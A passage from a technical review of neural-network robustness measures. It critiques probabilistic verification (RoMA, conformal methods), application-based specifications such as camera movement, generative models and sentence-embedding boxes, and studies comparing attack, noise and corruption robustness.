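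But the values were normally distributed for fewer than 13% of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. For the others, RoMA applies the Box-Cox transformation, which raises the values to whatever power makes them closest to a bell curve. It then retests them for normality and gives no score if they fail. RoMA produced a score for about 90% of the images in an experiment with perturbations of up to 0.04 per pixel. The average failure probability varied by category, from 0.61% for trucks to 2.89% for cats. Levy and Katz suggest that engineers could set different limits for different categories, for example a stricter one for stop signs than for parking signs.

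A thousand samples can show that the middle of a distribution looks normal, but they contain almost no information about events with a probability of one in a billion. Levy and Katz's further claim that the normality test guarantees sound scores is therefore too strong.

The 2025 comparison with Exact Count doesn't settle this. RoMA took about 8 minutes per network, and its scores were within one percentage point of the exact results on all six networks that Exact Count finished. But the true failure rates were between 10.6% and 95%. At such rates, counting the failures among 10,000 random samples would be about as accurate, and it wouldn't require assuming a normal distribution.

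Levy and colleagues also applied RoMA to two versions of BERT, a language model with 110 million parameters, trained to classify sentences as positive or negative. When they replaced words with similar ones, the scores were 97.18% and 96.60%, and the values were normally distributed for 82% and 75% of the sentences. With typing errors, the values failed the normality test even after the transformation. One version's score of 94.44% was still close to the exact result of 94.61%, which the researchers could compute by trying every possible replacement of a single character. This is encouraging, but the model's failures were again common.

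Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz (2023), in *gRoMA*, extend the method to whole categories by averaging RoMA's scores over a sample of images. They count a failure when the confidence in the category changes by at least a set amount, 0.07 in the experiment. With 100 images per category, scores ranged from 99.52% for cats and ships to 99.91% for airplanes. All the airplane images showed the Airbus A320-200, an airliner the researchers had expected to score well.

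The differences between categories are much smaller than gRoMA's error margin of 5 percentage points. Even this margin depends on an assumption. gRoMA uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of n samples is likely to be from the true average:

Pr[error ≥ t] ≤ 2e^(−2nt²/w²)

Here w is the width of the range in which every value must lie. Scores can range from 0 to 1, so w is 1. With 100 images and an error of 0.05, the bound on the probability is 1.2, which is useless because it is above 1. gRoMA instead assumes that all scores lie within five standard deviations of the average, which brings the bound below 0.16% for every category. A few images with very low scores could break this assumption without appearing in a sample of 100.

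Levy and Perl propose using these tools to certify rates as low as 10⁻⁹ and suggest calculating the required number of samples with Hoeffding's inequality. An error of 10⁻⁹ with 99% confidence requires about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images, which would take 73,000 years to test at a million images per second. The aviation limit is also per hour, and a camera that takes 30 images per second produces 108,000 an hour. Levy and Perl illustrate their proposal with an emergency braking system but report no measurements for it.

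### Conformal verification

Conformal inference ranks samples instead of assuming a normal distribution. NNV and its successor n2v, two verifiers from Vanderbilt University, offer it, and Ladner and colleagues list both among the entrants in the 2026 competition. *NNV3* (2026) presents it as a separate mode alongside NNV's sound analysis. This mode can handle larger networks and inputs but provides only a probabilistic guarantee.

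Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space*, describe a version for networks that label every pixel of an image, for example as road or pedestrian. They run the network on 4,000 random perturbations of an image and construct a region around the outputs. They then draw 8,000 more perturbations, called the calibration set, and give each a score for how far its output lies from the region. Finally, they enlarge the region by the second-highest score. A pixel counts as robust if its original label stays ahead everywhere in the enlarged region. The guarantee has two levels:

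Pr[ Pr[a new output lies in the region] > 0.999 ] > 0.997

The inner probability concerns one new random perturbation of the same image, drawn from the same distribution. The outer probability concerns the calibration set, which may be unrepresentative. The region is too small only if at most one of the 8,000 calibration samples came from the worst 0.1% of perturbations. On average eight would, and the chance of at most one is about 9 × e⁻⁸, or 0.3%.

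For a single question, such as whether an image keeps its label, plain sampling gives much the same guarantee more simply. The region is useful because it covers all the outputs at once. An image of 720 by 960 pixels has 691,200 labels, one for each pixel. Separate guarantees of 99.9% for each label would not give a useful guarantee for the whole image, because each pixel might fail on different perturbations. Hashemi and colleagues' method took an average of 18 minutes for a network that labels every pixel and has 12.5 million parameters. A simpler version, with a guarantee of 99% instead of 99.9%, took 3.5 minutes for a network with 66 million parameters.

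Up to one perturbation in 1,000 can produce an output outside the region, so this method may accept a property that has a counterexample. In the competition, a correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150, so reporting such a property as proved is risky. SobolBox, another entrant, searches for the extreme outputs and reports that a property holds if none of the outputs it finds comes close enough to violate it. Its developer describes these answers as high-confidence but unsound, and they come with no stated probability.

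### Whose distribution?

All these numbers depend on the distribution chosen for the perturbations. Levy and Katz mention scratches on a camera lens as a cause of random failures, but their experiments change each pixel independently. A scratch changes many neighbouring pixels together, which independent noise almost never does. A score of 99% under such noise is therefore weak evidence of robustness to scratches.

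Supporters reply that the definition works with any distribution, so engineers can use recordings of real disturbances. Mangal and colleagues expect the true distribution to be unknown in most cases and suggest using a standard one. A standard distribution may be good enough for comparing two networks, but it can't give the failure rate of a deployed system.

Levy and Perl want regulators and developers to agree on a list of conditions and how often each occurs. The total failure rate is the sum of each condition's failure rate multiplied by its frequency. Suppose a network fails on one image in a million because of ordinary sensor noise, which is always present, and on one in 10,000 of the images with glare, which affects 2% of all images. The total is 3 in a million. If glare turns out to affect 10% of images, the total rises to 11 in a million, although the network hasn't changed. Writing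 the frequencies down at least lets other people check them.

Conditions left out of the tests are a bigger problem. If 1% of the inputs in use come from such conditions, the network might fail on all of them. A bound of one in a million for the tested conditions then guarantees only that the total failure rate is below about 1%, however many samples support it. Levy and Perl propose monitoring the system in use, switching to a safe fallback when conditions leave the tested range, and testing again after every significant change. The guarantee then also depends on how reliably the monitor detects unfamiliar conditions.

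### When someone is looking for the failures

Defenders of worst-case measures object that an attacker may find a failure in seconds even if its probability under random perturbations is only 10⁻¹². Webb and colleagues concede that the distance to the nearest counterexample may matter more against an effective adversary, and that their method can miss counterexamples that occupy too little of the ball.

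The usual reply is to restrict the measure to settings without an adversary. Mangal and colleagues build this restriction into their definition, and Levy and Katz argue that aircraft systems, which operate in large numbers for many years, are more likely to encounter random disturbances than malicious ones. This is reasonable for a sensor inside a sealed system but less convincing for a car's camera, since anyone can put a sticker on a road sign. Randomized smoothing does obtain a worst-case guarantee from random samples, but the guarantee applies to a modified classifier that takes a vote over many noisy copies of each input.

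## The case for perturbations drawn from the application

If a picture of a handwritten digit moves one pixel to the right, people still read the same digit. But the move can turn black pixels along the edge of a stroke white, which makes the L∞ distance between the two pictures 1, the same as between an all-black image and an all-white one. A perturbation ball that contains the moved digit is therefore too large to be useful. A ball of radius 0.1 excludes the moved digit but contains every image made by changing each of the 784 pixels independently by up to 0.1, and a camera would hardly ever produce such an image.

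Researchers who want perturbations to come from the application argue that a proof about a ball around an input can leave out changes that will happen, and that a network can fail verification because of changes that won't. A ball suits language even less well. "Are you a robot?" and "Am I talking to a machine?" mean nearly the same but have almost no words in common, while adding "not" to a sentence can reverse its meaning. Vehicle's *Proving Neural Network Robustness*, a tutorial for a specification language, presents the ball as only the simplest way to capture the assumption that "semantically" similar images belong to the same class.

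Specifying the relevant changes directly can also make proofs easier, because fewer varying inputs allow fewer combinations of neuron states, as with ACAS Xu. Suppose only brightness matters, and changing it adds the same amount b to every pixel. Each first-layer sum then changes in proportion to b, so each first-layer neuron switches state at most once as b increases, and fifty of these neurons divide the range of b into at most 51 pieces. The effective input dimension, the number of input values that can vary independently, has fallen from 784 to 1.

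### System, environment and specification

Dreossi and colleagues offer a general scheme for such cases. A typical verification problem consists of a system S, the environment E in which it operates, and a specification φ. The task is to show that S satisfies φ while operating in E, written S ∥ E ⊨ φ. For robustness, the network is the system, and the environment is whatever alters its inputs.

Given an input x, the network fails if some altered input x* meets three constraints:

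1. x* belongs to a set of admissible inputs.
2. The distance between x and x*, under a chosen measure, is within a limit α.
3. The alteration changes the network's behaviour in a stated way, by at least β.

Local robustness is the case in which every image is allowed, distance is measured by a norm, and any change of label counts as a failure. An engineer can change each of these conditions separately, for example by allowing only images that a camera could take, or by measuring distance in metres of camera movement.

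The scheme can use a renderer, a program that turns a description of a scene, such as the positions of cars on a road, into the picture the network receives. The search for failures is then a search over scenes. The specification can also cover the whole vehicle, so that a wrong answer from the network matters only if it makes the vehicle break a requirement. For example, a braking system that misses a distant car in one frame but still stops the vehicle in time has not failed.

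### Camera movement

A renderer is usually too complicated to include in a proof. The MetaRoom benchmark, one of the yearly competition's benchmarks that Ladner and colleagues describe, uses bounds on pixel values instead. Its designers started from a dense three-dimensional scan of indoor scenes and computed the images a camera would take as it moved slightly along one axis or turned slightly around another. They recorded the lowest and highest value that each of the image's 5,376 colour values reached during the movement. The verifier then has to prove that the network assigns the same one of 20 labels to every image within these bounds.

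The movements are far smaller than the shaking of a camera on a moving robot. Typical radii are 0.01 millimetres for translation and 0.00025 degrees for rotation, which shifts the view of an object five metres away by about 0.02 millimetres.

The difficulty probably arises partly because the bounds treat the pixels as independent, although a single camera movement determines all of them. When the camera moves sideways, one edge of a chair may get darker as the other gets lighter, but the box defined by the bounds also contains images in which both get darker. A proof for the whole box is still valid for every real camera position in the range, but a counterexample may be an image that no camera position produces.

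Engineers could verify a longer movement in pieces. A proof with a radius of 10⁻⁵ metres covers 2 × 10⁻⁵ metres of travel, so 500 proofs would cover a centimetre. This works for one kind of movement at a time. But a camera can move along three axes and turn around three, and if each of the six ranges were divided into 500 pieces, covering every combination would take about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ proofs.

### Changes made by a generative model

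No formula describes how a face changes with age or expression, but a generative model can learn such variation from examples. Its generator turns a list of random numbers, called a latent vector, into an image. Small changes to the latent vector tend to alter features such as hair or lighting, whereas small changes to pixels only add noise.

Buzhinsky, Nerinovsky and Tripakis (2020), in *Metrics and Methods for Robustness Evaluation of Neural Networks with Generative Models*, moved the usual measures of robustness into this latent space. Their latent vectors l follow a standard normal distribution, and they perturb them by

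l′ = (l + ε·δ) / √(1 + ε²)

where δ is random noise from the same distribution. Adding the noise raises the variance of each number from 1 to 1 + ε², and the division brings it back to 1. Perturbed vectors are therefore as typical as the originals, even when ε is large.

The simplest of their metrics is a classifier's accuracy on generated images, or on real images that the generative model has encoded and reconstructed. Another is its accuracy under random latent noise. The rest use an attack that searches for the nearest latent vector whose image the classifier mislabels. Latent severity is the average distance to such vectors, and latent adversarial accuracy is the share of images for which the distance exceeds a chosen threshold.

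The researchers tested five small classifiers on each of three tasks: reading digits, labelling faces as male or female, and telling bedrooms from churches. The table shows three of the five classifiers for the face and scene tasks. Both distances are scaled L2 norms, and the latent distances are for reconstructed images at ε = 0.5.

| Task | Training | Accuracy | Average distance, pixels | Average distance, latent |
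|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | one pass only | 95.0% | 0.0037 | 0.080 |
| Faces | ordinary | 97.5% | 0.0041 | 0.097 |
| Faces | on noisy images | 96.8% | 0.0143 | 0.096 |
| Scenes | one pass only | 94.3% | 0.0025 | 0.079 |
| Scenes | ordinary | 98.0% | 0.0031 | 0.106 |
| Scenes | on noisy images | 93.5% | 0.0167 | 0.098 |

Training on noisy images made the pixel distance 3.5 times as large for faces and more than five times as large for scenes, but it didn't increase the latent distance. Across the face and scene classifiers, latent robustness tended to rise with ordinary accuracy and showed no positive association with pixel robustness. Digit classifiers with more pixel robustness, however, also tended to have more latent robustness. For faces and scenes, the smallest latent change that fooled a pixel-robust classifier altered the image more than the smallest one that fooled an ordinary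 classifier.

These distances come from an attack, so they may be too large. The generator is a second source of error. At ε = 0.5, about half of the smallest successful changes to faces produced visible artefacts, which may have caused some of the classifiers' failures.

A verifier can replace the attack if engineers join the generator and the classifier into a single network. One competition benchmark does this for handwritten digits that a generator slants by varying amounts. Another puts a generator in front of a controller that steers an aircraft along a taxiway using camera images. The combined network has only four inputs: the aircraft's sideways position, its heading error, and two latent variables for the surroundings. Each proof covers only images that the generator can produce, and the verifier has to analyze the generator's neurons as well as the controller's.

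### Sentences in a box

The safeNLP benchmark applies verification to text. One of its two data sets contains questions asking a chatbot whether it is human, which EU law requires it to answer honestly. The other contains medical queries, where bad advice could do harm. A small network with 128 ReLUs has to recognise these sentences so that a larger system can handle them safely.

The designers made variants of each sentence by changing characters and words and by having Vicuna, a language model, rephrase it. Another model, Sentence-BERT, turned the variants into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent meaning. In the benchmark, each embedding has 30 numbers. The specification requires the network to recognise every point in the smallest box that contains the embeddings of all the variants of a sentence.

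Most points in a box around the embeddings of paraphrases match no sentence, since the box contains infinitely many points and there are only finitely many sentences of a given length. Some of these points can also be far from every paraphrase. Suppose embeddings had only two numbers, and three paraphrases had the embeddings (0.1, 0.2), (0.2, 0.4) and (0.3, 0.6). They lie on a line, but the smallest box around them also contains (0.1, 0.6), which is far from all three. In 30 dimensions, a box has 60 faces, so 60 or fewer paraphrases are enough to fix its position. It has about a billion corners, and nearly all of them may be far from any real text.

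A proof for the whole box covers every paraphrase used to build it. But a counterexample may not correspond to any text a person could type, and the box may contain sentences with a different meaning, which the network would have to misclassify to pass verification. The designers chose boxes over balls because a box can be wide in some directions and narrow in others and is still easy for a verifier to process.

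### Neighbourhoods that a verifier finds

*VeNuS* (2022) looks for the largest neighbourhood in which a network is robust, instead of fixing the neighbourhood in advance. In a ball, every pixel has the same margin, so the most sensitive pixel limits all the others. If one pixel can safely change by only 0.1 and another by 0.5, the largest robust ball has a radius of 0.1.

The method widens each pixel's range separately, using a verifier to find directions in which the neighbourhood can grow while remaining robust. One version works with any verifier, while the other modifies the verifier to also compute the gradient of its result, which measures how each change in the neighbourhood affects the proof's safety margin.

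The resulting neighbourhoods contained 10⁴⁰⁷ times as many distinct images as the corresponding balls, but their average diameter was only 1.28 times as large. The increase in diameter is the more informative figure, because the number of images is a product over all pixels and so small increases in each pixel's range multiply. For an image with 3,072 colour values, widening every range by a factor of 1.28 would alone give about 10³²⁹ times as many images.

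Such a neighbourhood describes where a network is robust, which may differ from where it should be. Engineers can use it to see where in an image the network tolerates changes, but they still need a requirement from the application to decide whether the network is robust enough.

### Rules about the right answer

Some specifications don't involve closeness. The ten properties in the ACAS Xu benchmark each link a region of flight situations to acceptable advisories. For example, if an intruder is straight ahead and flying towards the aircraft, the network must not output "clear of conflict". The competition checks four of the properties on all 45 networks and each of the other six on a single network, which makes 186 queries.

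Unlike local robustness, these rules mention the right answer, so a network that always advised "clear of conflict" would fail.

Monotonicity is a rule about how the output should change. A function f is monotonic in its first input if

x₁ ≤ x₁′ and xⱼ = xⱼ′ for all other j ⇒ f(x) ≤ f(x′)

Databases use networks to estimate how many records a search will return, and widening the search should never lower the estimate, a property called monotonicity. The aerospace company Collins proposed a similar property for a network that predicts the remaining life of a mechanical component from sensor data. Its verification queries shift the inputs by 5% to 20% from a recorded point. Monotonicity restricts only the direction in which the output moves, not how far, so it can hold where Definition 2 fails.

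Other rules come from physics. In a benchmark for electricity grids, a neural network predicts how much power each generator should supply, and the verifier checks whether the power entering and leaving each point on the grid balances to within a tolerance. But its designers admit that their changes to the demand for power don't exactly follow physical laws, so part of the specification is still artificial.

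### Would an expert call it an error?

If balls contain the wrong images, many of the counterexamples that verifiers find should be harmless. *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks* (Afzal, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) tests this, counting a counterexample as a false positive if a domain expert would accept the network's answer. In one case, the verifier α,β-CROWN altered a handwritten 0 until the network labelled it 6, but the altered digit did look like a 6.

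No expert could inspect thousands of images, so the researchers used other networks instead. For handwritten digits, they used nine classifiers and accepted any label that at least three of them gave. For CIFAR-10, they used 13 classifiers and required at least four to agree on a label. An ambiguous image could have several accepted labels.

The stand-in classified 190 of 3,320 digit counterexamples (5.7%) and 75 of 2,231 CIFAR-10 counterexamples (3.4%) as false positives. The paper's headline figures, 6.9% and 1.95%, each match the counts for a single network.

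The researchers then checked the images for one network of each kind by hand. For the digit network, 79 of 695 counterexamples were false positives, or 11.4%, though the paper gives 12.86%. The ensemble of other classifiers had identified only 35 of the 79. For the CIFAR-10 network, 35 of 615 counterexamples were false positives, and the ensemble had identified eight of them. The ensemble is a poor substitute for an expert because it missed more than half of the false positives for both networks.

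Afzal and colleagues also changed the specification to let the network give any label that the ensemble accepted for the original image. On the same digit network, 22 of the 682 counterexamples (3.2%) were now false positives. The number of genuine errors rose from 616 to 660, so many balls with a harmless counterexample also contained a real mistake. The number of images that passed rose only from 294 to 307, out of 993.

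So at these radii, few of the failures come from images whose label should change. The study doesn't address the other complaint about balls. A digit covered in carefully chosen specks may still be an obvious 1 to a person, so labelling it 3 counts as a real error, even if no scanner would produce those specks.

### A format for richer specifications

Until recently, the standard file format for specifications, VNN-LIB 1.0, made many of these properties awkward to write. It assumed one network with one input and one output. In the taxiing benchmark, comparing the controller with a linear model of it required extra connections that copied the inputs to the outputs, because the format didn't support constraints involving both.

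In *VNN-LIB 2.0*, Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) object that such workarounds change the network, so the verifier no longer checks the file that engineers deploy. The new version of the format can describe several networks, several inputs and outputs for each network, and values inside hidden layers. It also records the number type of each variable, such as 32-bit floating point.

A monotonicity query can now declare two copies of the same network. The first input can be larger in the second copy, the other inputs are equal, and the solver searches for a case where the second copy's output is lower. If no such case exists, the network is monotonic in that input. One keyword marks the two copies as identical, so the solver can reuse the bounds from one in the other. Another marks networks with the same structure but different weights, such as a network before and after retraining.

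Roy and colleagues also give the format a precise mathematical meaning, which they formalised in the proof assistant Agda. Version 1.0 of the format lacked one, and developers of different verifiers had adopted incompatible variants.

The format makes a property easier to state, but someone still has to find a suitable set of inputs. Its arithmetic is limited to addition, subtraction and multiplication, so a camera rotation that requires sines and cosines still has to be built into a network or replaced by a box of pixel bounds. Verifiers also don't support all of the new features yet. In the 2026 competition, some used the older version of a benchmark when the new one contained a construct they couldn't process.

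### What the international standard asks for

The International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission publish ISO/IEC 24029, a series on assessing the robustness of neural networks. Part 1, a technical report (ISO/IEC, 2021), sets out a typical workflow and divides the methods into statistical, formal and empirical.

Part 2 (ISO/IEC, 2023) is a full standard on how to select, apply and manage formal methods to prove robustness properties. The assessment begins with the domain, the set of inputs that a claim is about. It then covers four kinds of property: stability (whether the answer stays the same), sensitivity (how much the output changes), relevance (how much each input matters) and reachability (which outcomes are possible). Each has its own criterion for judging the result, which may be a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive answer.

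Stability and sensitivity correspond roughly to Definitions 1 and 3. Starting with the domain suits the application-based view, because the assessor must then say which inputs matter before proving anything about them. But an assessor who chooses a pixel ball as the domain can follow the standard just as well, because it covers only method.

Part 3, on statistical methods, exists as a draft that ISO/IEC (2025) circulated for comment. Voting on it closed on 28 April 2026.

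### Who vouches for the set?

Critics object that someone has to build and justify each of these sets by hand, whereas a norm ball needs only a radius. They also object that the builder may leave out the condition that causes an accident. MetaRoom covers two kinds of camera movement but not blur or a failing light. A generator trained on pictures of dry roads may be unable to produce wet ones, in which case a proof over its latent space would not cover rain.

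Defenders of perturbations drawn from the application can answer that the ball also leaves out some perturbations, and that this is harder to notice when it is described by a single number. A ball of radius 0.1 doesn't cover blur, a wet road or a digit that has moved by one pixel. Readers can at least see what a specification in terms of camera movement covers, and an expert in cameras can dispute it.

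Builders can also estimate how much a set omits. Suppose they make a box from n random paraphrases of a sentence, each with a 30-number embedding. A new paraphrase from the same source falls outside the box only if at least one of its 30 numbers is higher or lower than in all the others. For each number, the chance of being the highest is at most 1/(n + 1), and so is the chance of being the lowest, so the total chance of falling outside is at most 60/(n + 1). With 100 paraphrases this bound is 59%, which guarantees very little. Getting it down to 1% takes about 6,000 paraphrases. The estimate applies only to paraphrases from the same source, and real users may write differently from Vicuna.

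The objection is weakest where a few physical quantities describe every relevant change, as in ACAS Xu, because engineers can measure those quantities and know their ranges. For photographs and text, the set of perturbations usually depends on a learned generator, whose mistakes become part of the specification. In both cases, an attacker may also make changes outside the set. A sticker on a road sign, for example, need not resemble anything in the generator's training data.

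## Do the measures agree about the same network?

The choice between measures of robustness matters when they rank the same networks differently. If they all ranked networks in the same order, engineers could use the one that takes the least computation, which would usually be random sampling.

### Which guarantees imply which

A guarantee for a whole region implies local guarantees inside it. If Definition 2 holds in a region D, then Definition 3 holds with the same δ and ε at every point whose perturbation ball lies inside D, because Definition 3 is the special case in which one of the two inputs is fixed. But local proofs for a finite set of points imply nothing about the rest of the region. Given a network proved robust around 10,000 test images, someone could add neurons that output zero inside those balls but change the label elsewhere, and every local proof would still hold.

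A locally robust network has a failure probability of zero for noise that stays inside the ball. The converse nearly holds if the network's outputs vary continuously and the noise can reach every part of the ball. If a wrong label scores strictly higher than the correct one at some point in the ball, it also does so at all points close enough to that one, and the noise has some chance of landing among them. A failure probability of exactly zero therefore rules out every counterexample except ties, where two labels share the highest score. But if engineers accept any probability above zero, even 10⁻¹², the ball may contain other counterexamples.

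The results also depend on what has to stay the same. In *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property*, Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2021) trained small networks on pictures of clothing and traffic signs, then used Marabou to check three requirements in a ball around each test image. These were that the label stays correct, that the outputs move by no more than a fixed distance, and that the outputs move by no more than a fixed multiple of the change in the input (a Lipschitz bound). A Lipschitz bound implies a fixed-distance requirement within the ball, but the reverse is false, because a tiny but abrupt change in the outputs can stay within the fixed distance and still break the Lipschitz bound.

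For one clothing network, Marabou proved the label requirement for 34% of the images, the fixed-distance requirement for 100% and the Lipschitz requirement for none. As with Definition 3, the label can change even when the outputs change very little. For an ordinarily trained clothing network, Marabou could prove the label requirement for only 1.5% of the images, although more than 98% of randomly sampled perturbations met an even stricter version of it.

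Wurm (2024), in *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks*, proved that for ReLU networks and the L∞ norm, a program can quickly convert a question about labels into one about a fixed output distance, and vice versa. The two questions are therefore similarly hard to answer. But the conversion changes the network, so the result doesn't show that the two definitions rank networks alike.

### A linear classifier with 3,072 inputs

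A linear classifier shows how far apart the worst case and the failure probability can be. Suppose it has 3,072 inputs, as for a CIFAR-10 photograph, and a particular image lies at an L2 distance of 1 from the flat boundary between two labels. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 on each input has a typical length of 0.2 × √3,072, or about 11. This is 11 times the distance to the boundary, but the probability that the noise changes the label is only

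Φ(−1/0.2) = Φ(−5) ≈ 2.9 × 10⁻⁷

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The label therefore changes about 3 times in 10 million. A perturbation of length 1.001 aimed straight at the boundary changes it every time.

This is because only movement towards the boundary can change the label. The noise has independent components in 3,072 perpendicular directions, only one of which points at the boundary. The component in that direction has a standard deviation of 0.2, regardless of the number of inputs. The other 3,071 make up nearly all of the noise's length but only move the image parallel to the boundary. With three inputs, noise with the same standard deviation would have a typical length of 0.35 and the same chance of changing the label.

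Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) proved in *Robustness of classifiers* that with d inputs, a perturbation in a random direction typically has to be about √d times as long as the shortest successful one. In this example, √d is 55. The result also holds for nonlinear classifiers if their boundaries are flat enough. An attacker who can choose the best perturbation within a random subspace with 1% of the dimensions needs one only about ten times as long as the shortest.

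The numbers differ enormously, but for a linear classifier the two measures still agree on rankings at any one image. With the noise fixed, a greater distance to the boundary always means a lower failure probability. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, write the relation as

distance = −σΦ⁻¹(μ)

where σ is the noise's standard deviation and μ is the error rate. An error rate of 1% at σ = 0.1 puts the boundary at a distance of 0.23.

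The ranking can reverse when the boundary isn't flat. Suppose a second classifier's boundary is made up of 1,000 flat pieces around the image, in perpendicular directions, each at a distance of 1.05. Its robustness radius is 5% larger than the first classifier's. But noise with σ = 0.2 has about a 7.6 × 10⁻⁸ chance of crossing each piece, or about 7.6 × 10⁻⁵ in total. The classifier with the larger radius therefore fails about 260 times as often.

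Ford and colleagues tested how well the linear formula describes real networks. For each image, they found the noise level at which a network made 1% errors, then used an attack to search for the nearest error. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, most distances were close to the formula's prediction, but the distance for an individual image can differ a lot from it. For a photograph of a panda, the formula predicted a "miniature poodle" error at a distance of 0.246, and the attack found one at 0.189. It also found an error with a different label at 0.024.

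If a network makes errors at a rate μ under Gaussian noise, at least half of the noisy images lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error, whatever the shape of the network's decision boundary. Frequent failures under noise therefore guarantee that many noisy images have adversarial examples nearby, but rare failures don't rule them out.

### Attacks and random noise on the same networks

The largest direct comparison, *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), tested 229 networks on seven data sets. The table shows its results for ten CIFAR-10 networks that all use the ResNet-18 architecture. The attack takes 20 small steps, each in a direction that increases the network's error, and can change each colour value by up to 8/255, or about 0.03. The noise columns give the share of uniformly random perturbations that leave the label correct, counting only images that the network labels correctly without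 noise. The last seven rows are forms of adversarial training.

| Training | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Correct under noise, 0.03 | Correct under noise, 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.85% | 0.00% | 97.64% | 61.65% |
| On uniform noise | 94.17% | 0.05% | 99.12% | 82.32% |
| On the worst of the random noise (CVaR) | 89.91% | 33.45% | 98.67% | 78.62% |
| AT-PR | 86.35% | 46.53% | 99.68% | 97.01% |
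| KL-PGD | 87.55% | 48.43% | 99.63% | 96.54% |
| PGD | 83.83% | 49.46% | 99.63% | 96.59% |
| TRADES | 83.34% | 53.15% | 99.55% | 96.33% |
| CLP | 81.47% | 53.34% | 99.53% | 96.29% |
| MART | 82.26% | 53.84% | 99.56% | 95.92% |
| ALP | 73.98% | 54.08% | 99.27% | 95.16% |

At the same radius, the ordinary network scores 97.64% under noise but gives no correct answers under attack. Training on noise improves the noise score but gives almost no protection from attacks. Adversarial training improves both, so Zhang and colleagues cautiously suggest that there may be little practical need for separate training methods for random perturbations.

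Both measures separate the seven adversarially trained networks from the other three, but they rank those seven in almost exactly opposite orders. The rank correlation between accuracy under attack and the noise score at 0.1 is −0.96 for the seven, where −1 would be an exact reversal, and 0.32 for all ten.

The different ways of counting images don't explain the reversal. Multiplying each noise score by the network's ordinary accuracy, so that it also covers all images, only changes the correlation to −0.93. But the seven noise scores differ by less than two percentage points, and using AutoAttack weakens the correlation to −0.68. The reversal also doesn't hold for every network. For DeiT-Small, a transformer (a network design that first became popular for language), CLP training came first among the adversarial methods on both measures.

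### Attacks and natural corruptions

Independent noise is a poor substitute for blur, fog, image compression or scratches on a lens. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025) compared three kinds of robustness in 326 ImageNet networks: to attacks, to corruptions such as compression and changes in contrast, and to unfamiliar kinds of image such as sketches and silhouettes. They divided each score by the network's ordinary accuracy.

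Robustness to attacks had a rank correlation of 0.01 with robustness to corruptions and −0.08 with robustness to unfamiliar images, neither significantly different from zero. The correlation between robustness to corruptions and robustness to unfamiliar images was 0.80. An engineer choosing among these networks for use in bad weather would therefore learn almost nothing from how they rank under attack.

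This result depends on which networks are in the sample. When Hesse and colleagues used a smaller set resembling one from an earlier study, the correlation between robustness to attacks and robustness to corruptions rose to 0.65. It was negative for convolutional networks and positive for transformers. Most of the 326 networks also had little resistance to attacks, so there was little difference between them to rank. AutoAttack reduced the average attack score from 0.20 to 0.04. Its ranking had a correlation of only 0.64 with the one from the two simpler attacks in the main study, so two measures of the same kind of robustness can disagree considerably.

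In 11 matched pairs of networks, adversarial training raised the average attack score from 0.12 to 0.52. The corruption score fell from 0.66 to 0.62 and the score on unfamiliar images rose from 0.60 to 0.63, but both changes could be due to chance.

A network can also have high average accuracy across corruptions but a serious weakness to one of them. In Ford and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, adversarial training improved the average. But on the most severe contrast changes, the adversarially trained network was only 55.3% accurate, compared with 85.7% for the ordinary one.

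Even the choice between absolute and relative scores can change which network looks best. *Extending ZACH-ViT to Robust Medical Imaging* (2026) compares several networks on medical images. ZACH-ViT had the best average rank on both unaltered and corrupted images. A competitor, ABMIL, kept 96% of its original performance under corruption, compared with 92% for ZACH-ViT, but ABMIL's original performance was lower on most of the data sets. A hospital would probably care more about the number of correct diagnoses than about the share of performance retained.

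Measures based on learned image variation can disagree with pixel measures too, as Buzhinsky and colleagues found for faces and scenes.

### Do any of the measures predict failures in use?

The best way to settle the dispute would be to show that a measure taken before deployment predicts which networks fail most often afterwards. No published study appears to have tested this. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of the literature on attacks, lists eight assumptions that researchers rely on without explicitly validating them. Two of these are that robustness to a fixed set of attacks represents safety and that average robustness approximates worst-case safety.

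Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, come closest. They tested networks that label every pixel of a street scene on artificially corrupted images and on real photographs taken at night or in fog, rain and snow. Average performance on the artificial corruptions had a Pearson correlation of 0.759 with performance on the real photographs, where 1 would mean the results lie on a straight line. The correlation was 0.867 for snow but only 0.349 for fog. It was lower still, at 0.270, between performance under artificial brightness changes and performance at night.

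Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that artificial corruptions are a reliable substitute for real photographs when comparing networks. That conclusion is reasonable for the average and for snow, but not for fog or darkness. Some of the correlation may also reflect ordinary accuracy, because better networks tend to do better on all images. The photographs come from a prepared data set, so the study doesn't show how often any network failed in a moving car.

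Other studies predict performance on altered or shifted data. *STAMP* (2026) introduces a score that needs no data from the new conditions. The score's average rank correlation with the accuracy of 27 networks on corrupted ImageNet pictures was 0.876. *Robustness quantification* (2025) assesses which individual predictions to trust, and reports that robustness measures handled shifted data better than uncertainty measures, especially when training data was scarce. Both results are encouraging, but neither involves failures after deployment.

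A network's errors also don't translate directly into failures of the whole system. Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, writes that how to connect the two rigorously is an open research question. The unit for measuring failure depends on the system too. Aviation limits are set per hour, but engineers assessing a nuclear plant's emergency shutdown system need the probability that it fails each time it has to act.

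In a direct test, researchers would record each measure for several networks built for the same task before deploying them, then count their errors in use. They would need about 235,000 inputs per network, with the right answer established for each, to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a network that fails on one input in 10,000 from one that fails on two. With only ten networks, a rank correlation below about 0.65 between a measure and the error counts could easily be due to chance. The researchers would also have to check whether the measure predicts failures better than ordinary accuracy does. To study failures caused by attacks, they would also need records of real attempted attacks, because even a very vulnerable network may have no such failures if nobody attacks it.

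## Can exact verification reach large networks?

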